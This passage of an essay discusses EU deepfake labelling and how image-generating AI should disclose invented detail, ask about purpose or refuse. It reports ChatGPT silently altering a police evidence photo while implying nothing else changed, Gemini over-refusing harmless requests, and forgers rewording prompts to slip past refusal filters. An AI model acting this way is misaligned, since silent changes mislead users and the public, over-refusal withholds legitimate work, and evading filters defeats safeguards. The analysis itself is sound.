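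The link to the original makes this rule more useful than one requiring only a label. A buyer who reads "digitally altered" beside a picture of a living room doesn't know whether the agent added a sofa or removed a crack in the ceiling. With the original, she can compare the two, as people could with the White House's picture and Noem's. Legislators could require the link because an estate agent's picture is nearly always meant to show what the property looks like, and an unaltered photograph nearly always exists. They couldn't assume either in a law on pictures in general, since a picture of an invented street, for example, has no original.

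### Five pictures under the EU test

The table applies the Commission's Guidelines to five pictures. It assumes that an organisation in the EU made or altered each one with AI after 2 August 2026 and then published it.

| Picture | Deep fake? | Visible label | How certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A drawn cartoon of a minister | No | Not required | Very |
| A photorealistic scene of the Peterloo massacre of 1819, in a history article | Probably | Standard label | Uncertain |
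| An invented flood victim in a news story | Yes | Standard label | Fairly, unless a court reads "existing" narrowly |
| A real product on a generated background | No, if the background doesn't mislead people about the product | Not required | Fairly |
| A sharpened news photograph | No, if the meaning is unchanged | Not required | Very for ordinary sharpening, much less for AI upscaling |

The cartoon may closely resemble the minister, but nobody will mistake a drawing for a record of something the minister did. The company whose model generated it must still add a machine-readable mark. If the satirist made the picture photorealistic, it could become a deep fake, though probably one that qualifies for the lighter disclosure.

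The hardest case is a photorealistic picture of Peterloo, where cavalry charged a crowd demanding the vote in Manchester in August 1819 and killed at least fifteen people. Nobody could have photographed the charge, because practical photography didn't exist yet. An informed adult would know that the picture is not a photograph, and might conclude that it doesn't falsely appear authentic. But some readers of a history article may well be twelve, and some adults don't know when photography began. Even readers who do know may believe invented details, such as where the soldiers stood, so the picture could also falsely appear truthful.

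In the European Commission's examples, an AI-generated cartoon of a historical event is exempt, as is a generated ancient city behind actors in a film. Untruthful depictions of events in documentaries, however, are likely to mislead, and the realistic Holocaust scenes need a standard label. A history article is more like a documentary than a feature film, so the publisher should probably label the picture. Unlike an archaeologist's notes on a reconstruction, the label alone wouldn't show readers which parts of the picture are based on evidence.

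The broad reading of "existing" covers the flood victim even though she resembles nobody in particular, because readers of a news story will assume that a reporter met her. The newspaper's editorial checks don't exempt it from disclosure, since that exemption covers only text. The word "generated" matters in the label because readers who saw only "AI" might think that the newspaper had touched up a photograph of a real woman.

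Whether a generated background makes a product photograph a deep fake depends largely on what it suggests about the product. An invented coastal road behind a photographed car is harmless decoration. If the road is instead a steep, muddy track that the car could not climb, the picture misleads buyers about what the car can do and may well be a deep fake. It is less clear whether the provider must mark the harmless version. The Commission treats removing a background as a minor edit, but requires marks on composites that change how a picture represents objects or events.

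Sharpening for clarity is on the Commission's list of standard edits, which need neither a mark nor a label. The list also includes some edits that press photographers' organisations forbid, such as adding pixels at the edge of a picture to change its shape. A photograph that needs no label under EU law can therefore still be ineligible for the World Press Photo contest.

Under the Guidelines, an edit stops being standard if it affects the meaning of the content. This test is hard to apply when a program sharpens a blurred photograph by inventing detail. A program that turned the phone in the blurred frame of Alex Pretti into a gun would have changed the meaning. But an editor with only that frame could not have known that the meaning had changed, and so could not have known whether the sharpened version needed a label.

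## What an image model should say, ask and refuse

An editor can't label the invented detail in a sharpened photograph if she doesn't know it is there. Many people now make and edit pictures by talking to a program such as ChatGPT or Gemini, in which a language model interprets the request and an image generator produces the picture. The program can warn the editor that it invents detail, ask what the picture is for, or decline to make it. How much of this it should do depends partly on whether the picture is the program's own answer to a question or something the user asked it to make up.

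### Sincere and performative pictures

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, distinguishes sincere assertions from performative ones. A sincere assertion is a claim Claude makes in its own voice as true. An assertion is performative when Claude and the user both know it doesn't express Claude's own view, as when the user asks for a persuasive essay or tells Claude to play a role. Anthropic's honesty norms apply only to sincere assertions, so the essay is not a lie even if it is one-sided, though Claude might add a caveat.

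The honesty section does not mention pictures. Elsewhere, Anthropic says it doesn't want Claude to produce deceptive "artifacts", but its examples are essays, code and summaries. The distinction between sincere statements and fiction still applies well to pictures. When a publisher asks for a picture of a flooded street for a novel's cover, both sides know that the street is imaginary. But a user who asks what a water vole looks like and gets a picture will take it as a sincere answer.

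Anthropic says Claude can explain what a tarot card means without vouching for fortune-telling, because the context makes clear that it is answering within the practice of tarot. An image model can likewise show someone what unicorns look like without claiming that they exist. The context is less clear when people ask what a Roman street looked like, because some may expect an artist's impression while others assume that the program has looked it up.

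The test of what both sides know also doesn't cover people who see the picture later. Van Ess knew that the crater in his picture of a Gaza hospital was invented, but a stranger looking at a screenshot would not. Anthropic's honesty norms cover only what Claude itself asserts, so Anthropic treats whether Claude should help a user deceive someone else as a question about avoiding harm. It generally considers harm that Claude causes directly worse than harm that someone else freely commits with Claude's help. It compares a locksmith who breaks into a house with one who teaches lockpicking to a future burglar, and adds that both may be in the wrong.

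This division seems right for pictures. A model that draws a crater on request has not lied to the public, just as Martha's editing software did not lie to Nora about the kiss. But the picture may mislead the public as badly as a lie would, so the model's honesty towards its user can't be the only standard.

### What OpenAI and Google say about pictures

OpenAI's equivalent document, the *Model Spec* (2025), has a broader written rule. By default, OpenAI's models should not mislead "the user, developer, or third parties", either by saying something untrue or by withholding something that would materially change the user's understanding. Users and developers can override this with explicit instructions. In one example, a user writing a satirical article asks for made-up government statistics, and the model supplies an unemployment rate. OpenAI comments that this isn't lying if the user has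 no "reasonable expectation of truth". As with Anthropic's test, a reader who later sees the figure outside the satire may well expect it to be true.

OpenAI's rules on lying give only examples in words, but the same document discusses a user's blurry photograph of a pill bottle. If the user asks what the pill is for, the model should say that it can't read the label and ask for the name of the medicine, not guess that it is ibuprofen. Applying the same rule to pictures that OpenAI's models produce would rule out much of what AI sharpening does.

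According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), the company revised its Model Spec in August 2026. The revision clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises and added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". Both subjects matter for pictures, since a user may ask to see an event that never happened or wrongly assume that an edit will leave the rest of a photograph alone. However, OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) presents the document as a target, not a description of how its models already behave.

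OpenAI's image-specific rules are mostly about which pictures to block. *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, OpenAI's safety report on its recent image models, warns that greater realism could allow "more convincing deepfakes", including sensitive pictures of real people, places or events, and says that these break OpenAI's usage policies. It describes filters and hidden marks, but not what ChatGPT should tell a user about the invented parts of a picture it delivers.

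Google's published rules are mainly addressed to users. One clause, quoted in ConductAtlas' *Google Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, forbids them to deceive others by claiming that generated content "was created solely by a human". The clause suits essays better than pictures, because someone who posts a fake image of a crater as news implies that a camera recorded it, not that a human made it. A broader ban on misleading activities would still cover that person.

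Google concedes in its *Policy guidelines* for the Gemini app that Gemini may sometimes break those guidelines, and says it expects users to act responsibly. Its *Learn about responses from Gemini Apps* adds that the responses don't represent Google's views and "should not be attributed to Google". This disclaimer is reasonable for a picture that a user designed. But when someone asks Gemini a factual question and gets a wrong picture, no one accepts responsibility for the claim, because the user never made it and Google disowns it.

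### When a picture is the model's own claim

Suppose a walker asks what a death cap, a deadly mushroom, looks like, and a model responds with a photorealistic picture. Even without words, the picture is the answer to his question, and he is relying on the model for details he didn't supply, such as the colour of the gills and the shape of the base.

A photorealistic picture of a mushroom is also a very confident answer, because it shows the cap in one exact colour, while a sentence can say that the cap is "usually" greenish. OpenAI ranks a confident wrong answer as the worst outcome, below a hedged wrong answer and no answer. Here a real photograph with a named source would be better than any generated picture, and a program that can search the web can usually find one.

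A model can also mislead its user by changing parts of a picture that it wasn't asked to change. In the summer of 2025 the police department in Westbrook, Maine, posted a photograph on Facebook of drugs and equipment it had seized from a house. Womack reports in *Maine PD apologizes after posting AI-edited drug bust photos on social media* that an officer had asked ChatGPT to add the department's badge. Hundreds of people commented, many on malformed text and muddled lines. The department denied using AI and suggested that whoever made the packaging might have used it. The officer then showed a captain the original, in which the packaging had ordinary English text. ChatGPT had redrawn the text and obscured or removed some of the items.

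The department apologised on 1 July. It said nobody there had realised the program would change anything else, and it invited reporters to see the real evidence (Patkin, 2025, *Maine police department apologizes for AI-doctored evidence photo*).

Nothing in the department's account suggests that ChatGPT told the officer it had left the rest of the photograph alone, but its silence implied that it had. Someone who asks a print shop to add a logo to a picture, and gets the picture back without comment, will assume that only the logo is new. If ChatGPT had written "I've added the badge and changed nothing else", it would have made the same false claim explicitly, leaving no room to deny it. Either way, this was not a performative assertion, because the officer had not asked for an invented picture.

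The error probably came from the way such programs edit. Many of them generate the whole picture again, using the original as a guide, so the small print on a package becomes something that only resembles small print. OpenAI has since improved this. In December 2025 it advertised "more precise editing", and it says that its 2.5 models let users change a picture while keeping "more of the details". Some details can still change, though, and better models may make those changes harder to catch. The commenters in Westbrook noticed gibberish, but they would have had much less reason to complain about a neatly printed label with the wrong words.

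A program can avoid the problem by pasting the badge on with ordinary editing software, which leaves every pixel outside the badge unchanged. It can also check a generated edit before describing it, by lining up the two versions and calculating the difference in brightness at each pixel. A pixel that went from 120 to 45, for example, has a difference of 75. Saving a file can shift values slightly, so the program ignores differences of a few points and marks the larger ones. In Westbrook, the marked areas would have included the packaging as well as the badge.

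If a user asks a program only to correct the lighting in her portrait and it also smooths her skin, the flattering change is much like a white lie. OpenAI and Anthropic both forbid their models to tell white lies in words.

Details that a model adds without being asked can also imply a claim. In February 2024, people who asked Gemini for a German soldier of 1943 received some pictures of Black and Asian people in Nazi-era uniforms, and its pictures of America's founders had similar errors. Google stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people on 22 February. The next day Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior executive, explained that Google had tuned the program to show a range of people but had not allowed for requests where a range was clearly wrong. The program had also become far too cautious and was refusing harmless requests.

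The original aim of showing a range of people was sensible. Someone who asks for a person walking a dog has left the person's appearance open, and users around the world would not want the same kind of face every time. A request for a German soldier of 1943 doesn't specify his face either, but an accurate picture has to reflect what such soldiers looked like. Gemini's users asked for a type of person and got pictures that misrepresented that type, much as the picture of the anatomically impossible rat misrepresented a rat.

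In August 2024 Google restored the ability to generate pictures of people, with a newer model and at first only for paying subscribers. It did not allow photorealistic pictures of identifiable individuals. That rule protects living people from some deepfakes, but it doesn't tell users which historical details came from the model rather than the prompt. The soldiers were easy to recognise as wrong, but few users would notice a wrong collar badge.

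Anthropic generally holds Claude to a higher standard for what it does unasked than for what a user requests. An image model can't follow a very strict version of that rule, because every picture contains hundreds of details that nobody requested. OpenAI's test is more practical. The company wants its models to be forthright about anything "a reasonable user might find surprising or consequential". That rarely includes the number of buttons on a coat, but it does include an item missing from a photograph of seized drugs.

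### Why search grounding cuts both ways

Some programs now search the web before they draw and pass what they find to the image generator. Developers call this search grounding. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of image generators and false evidence, mentions Google's Nano Banana 2, which can look up pictures, and OpenAI's GPT Image 2.5, which may reason about a request or search before it draws. With grounding, an illustration of a tram stop can have the right sign, and a picture of a water vole is less likely to have a rat's tail.

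The same accuracy also helps forgers. Wu and colleagues point out that a grounded model may put a real street sign or company logo into a picture of an incident that never happened. Viewers often check such details when they suspect a picture is fake, and grounding makes that check much less useful.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a viewer thinks a picture of a burning shop has a 50 per cent chance of being genuine. She checks the street sign against a map, and it matches. The sign matches in 99 per cent of genuine photographs. If it matches in only 20 per cent of fakes, the match should raise her estimate to about 83 per cent. If it matches in 95 per cent of grounded fakes, the match should raise her estimate only to about 51 per cent.

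Several fakes can also appear to confirm one another. Nano Banana Pro accepts up to fourteen reference pictures and can keep five people looking the same across pictures. A forger could therefore make pictures of the burning shop from three angles, with the same firefighter in each. Wu and colleagues conclude that agreement between pictures made from the same references is weak corroboration.

Apart from making images more realistic, grounding could help honest users check their facts. A program that looks up the front of a hospital to draw it in ruins could also look up whether anyone has reported an attack. It could then offer any real photographs it finds, or tell the user if it finds no report. A lack of reports would not prove that nothing happened, particularly in a place with few reporters, but it would warn a user who had only heard a rumour.

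### What a model can do before it delivers a picture

The least intrusive remedy is a sentence saying what the model invented, such as "The building follows photographs I found, but I made up the cars and the people." When a model has a lot to disclose about its actions, OpenAI wants it to summarise the main points first and offer a fuller account on request. For pictures, this account would resemble an archaeologist's paradata. It would have helped the Westbrook officer, who wanted an accurate photograph and could have fixed it.

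But a sentence in a chat doesn't stay with the picture when the user posts it. The sentence may also be wrong, because the language model that writes it may have little information about what the image generator did. A confident but incorrect list of invented details is worse than a general warning, since the user will trust whatever is not on the list. A model should say only what it can establish by comparing files or checking its sources. It also shouldn't mention obvious inventions. If every birthday card comes with a paragraph on the limits of AI, users will stop reading these warnings, even for pictures where they matter.

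An obviously drawn style is still apparent in a screenshot, so it is a good default when someone asks to see a real event and doesn't mention style. It should only be a default, because an architect may need to see how light falls on brick, and a novelist may want a photorealistic cover with no intent to deceive. A drawing can also mislead people about its age, since they may later mistake a generated picture in the style of an old engraving for a real one. Wu and colleagues note that even an imperfect picture can lead to a serious mistake if people defer to whoever sent it.

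An image model can ask what a picture is for, but users who intend to deceive will lie. The question can also be insulting, since most people who ask for a picture of a flooded street have innocent reasons. OpenAI tells its models to weigh the consequences of a wrong assumption against the inconvenience of a question. For instance, a model asked about colleges in Rochester should assume the user means the city in New York, say so, and answer.

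By that standard, a model should ask about pictures only in rare cases. Questions are most useful with honest people who haven't thought about the problem. If ChatGPT had asked the Westbrook officer whether the photograph showed evidence, the officer might well have realised that any other changes to it would matter. A question also makes later excuses harder. Someone who says that a picture is for a novel and then posts it as news can't claim to have misunderstood what the program was for.

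A label inside the picture reaches people who never see the chat. OpenAI puts visible moving watermarks on videos from its Sora model, but critics complained that they were "incredibly easy" to hide, according to Business & Human Rights Centre's *Generative AI companies respond to allegations of prioritising profits*. Even an intact label may leave out what viewers need to know. Wu and colleagues describe a fabricated video of a bridge collapse in the Chinese city of Chongqing. It was labelled as AI-generated, but the label didn't mention that the bridge was still standing. The authorities detained the person who published the video despite the label.

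The model can't always determine whether the bridge is standing either, but it can accurately label a picture generated from words alone "Not a record of any event", which would tell viewers more than "AI-generated". It should not label every picture this way. A fantasy picture of a dragon doesn't need the label, and experiments have found that AI labels can make people doubt true claims and trust unlabelled pictures slightly more. The label is best suited to photorealistic pictures of things that people might act on, such as a fire, a crash or an injured person.

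Refusing a request prevents the user from getting the picture, at least from that program. OpenAI checks the request and any uploaded pictures before drawing, then checks the result before showing it. It tested this system on prompts written to produce forbidden pictures. With one of its two 2.5 models, 77 per cent of the prompts led to an acceptable picture, the system blocked 21.9 per cent, and about 1.1 per cent led to a forbidden picture that a user would have seen. For political pictures, the share of prompts that led to a visible forbidden picture was 0.35 per cent.

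These are good results on a fixed set of prompts, but a forger can keep rewording a request, as BBC Verify did with Google Earth. Wu and colleagues recommend testing whole series of edits for this reason. A user could ask for a watercolour of a flood, then for a photographic style, then for a sign saying "Main Street", and no single step would look like a forgery. A forger can also run a model such as Alibaba's Qwen-Image 2.1 on their own computer, where no company checks the requests.

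Refusals therefore heavily affect people who are not determined to get around them. OpenAI's test did not measure this effect, because it included no innocent requests that the system could refuse by mistake. For example, NPR's reporters needed a picture of Kharg Island on fire to show what Google's tool allowed, and a charity may want to illustrate police violence without exposing a victim. When OpenAI relaxed its rules on pictures in March 2025, Joanne Jang, who led its work on model behaviour, described a move away from "blanket refusals in sensitive areas". *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* (Willison, 2025) quotes a passage in which she wrote that AI company employees should not be the arbiters of what people may create.

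Jang's argument is persuasive about taste and offence but weaker for a fake emergency, because the people harmed would not be the ones asking for creative freedom. Refusal makes most sense when the request itself shows that the user wants false evidence. A request for a photorealistic explosion at a named airport "that looks like a news photo from this morning" shows this, unlike a request for an explosion in a film scene.

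### Whether the publisher alone is responsible

One could object that image models don't need these habits, because whoever publishes a picture decides what it is used to claim. The publisher writes the caption, chooses the audience and knows whether the street is actually flooded. The model has none of this information when it generates the picture. Carmakers aren't held responsible for everything drivers do, and a company held responsible for every caption would refuse far too many requests.

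When a user designs a picture, responsibility for any deception rests mostly with that user. OpenAI's *Usage policies* forbid using its services to "manipulate or deceive people", which puts the duty on the person who intends to deceive. But when the Business & Human Rights Centre asked OpenAI about deceptive Sora videos, the company replied that the problem needed an "ecosystem-wide effort" and described its own part in that effort.

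The objection fails when the publisher depends on the model for the facts. The Westbrook department was responsible for denying that it had used AI before it compared the two pictures. But it could not have disclosed changes it didn't know about, and OpenAI could easily have had ChatGPT add a one-line warning. Anthropic compares Claude to a contractor who builds what clients want but won't break the safety codes that protect other people. Publishers are responsible for how they use a picture, but they can reasonably expect a warning about details the model changed, just as homeowners can expect a builder to mention a loose step.

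### Three requests

Suppose a history teacher asks an image model for a picture of the Peterloo massacre for a class of twelve-year-olds. The model has no reason to ask what the picture is for, since she has already said, and the violent subject is not a reason to refuse. Wu and colleagues count clearly labelled historical reconstructions among the good uses of image generators, and a history lesson is a natural place to use one.

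The model should draw Peterloo in a plainly modern style, because genuine prints of the massacre exist and a pupil might mistake an imitation engraving for a source from 1819. Searching would help with some details. For example, the model could copy the surviving green silk banner that marchers from Middleton carried. But the prints are partisan. George Cruikshank drew bloated cavalrymen hacking at women and children, so a model that copied him faithfully would reproduce his political views as well as the uniforms.

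When it delivers the picture, the model could tell the teacher that the cavalry, crowd and banner are based on evidence, while the faces and exact positions are invented. It should also say if it has toned down the violence, because a class that saw frightened people and some horses, but nobody hurt, would get the wrong idea of the massacre. Anthropic wants Claude to make clear when it is helping only in part, and not to imply that a weaker result is its best.

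If the teacher prefers a photorealistic version, the model can make one with a label in the picture. She might use it to teach her pupils why no photograph of Peterloo could exist.

The second user types "show me what the crash looked like". The user is asking for a fact, so by drawing a photorealistic picture the model would be claiming to know where the cars ended up and how badly they were damaged. The model first needs to know which crash the user means. If the conversation has been about a collision in the news, it should look for a published photograph and give the source. If there is none, it can say so and draw a plan of the road from above, showing only what the reports agree on. A plan can leave out details such as the driver's face or a phone in someone's hand. If a search finds no sign that the crash happened, the model should tell the user before showing any picture.

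The model should respond differently if the user was in the crash and wants to explain it to an insurer. It can then draw a plan from her description, labelled as her account. It should advise her against a photorealistic version, even for her own use, because people who see AI-altered pictures can come to remember the alterations. If an invented scene showed the other car with its lights off, she might later sincerely tell the insurer that they were off. If the user is writing a screenplay, the picture needs no such label and the model can make the crash as lifelike as she wants. The model can distinguish these cases by asking what the picture is for, and the answer matters enough here to justify the question.

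The third user uploads a picture and writes "sharpen this face". Suppose it is a blurred wedding photograph of her late grandfather. The model can improve the contrast without inventing anything. If she wants more, it should explain that the added detail will be plausible rather than recovered from the photograph, and suggest that she keep the original beside the new version. She knew him, so she can judge the likeness. In July 2025, OpenAI's *Creating images and videos in line with our policies* (2025) told users not to edit pictures of real individuals "without their explicit consent". Taken literally, that would forbid this edit because her grandfather can't consent, and it is hard to see whom the ban would protect.

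If the face instead comes from a shop's security camera, the user probably wants to find out who it is. The model should decline to generate a sharper version, even with a warning that the details are invented, because the only reason to want those details is to compare them with real people. OpenAI's advice about the blurry pill bottle applies here. The model can say it can't make out the face, ask for the original video, and offer to brighten the picture or combine several frames.

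A user might ask the model to sharpen a man's face in security footage, claiming he is her grandfather. The model can't disprove this, but a high camera angle and a running clock in the corner are reasons for caution. A refusal would deny her a nicer picture of him if she is telling the truth, but if she isn't, the sharpened face might resemble someone who was never in the shop.
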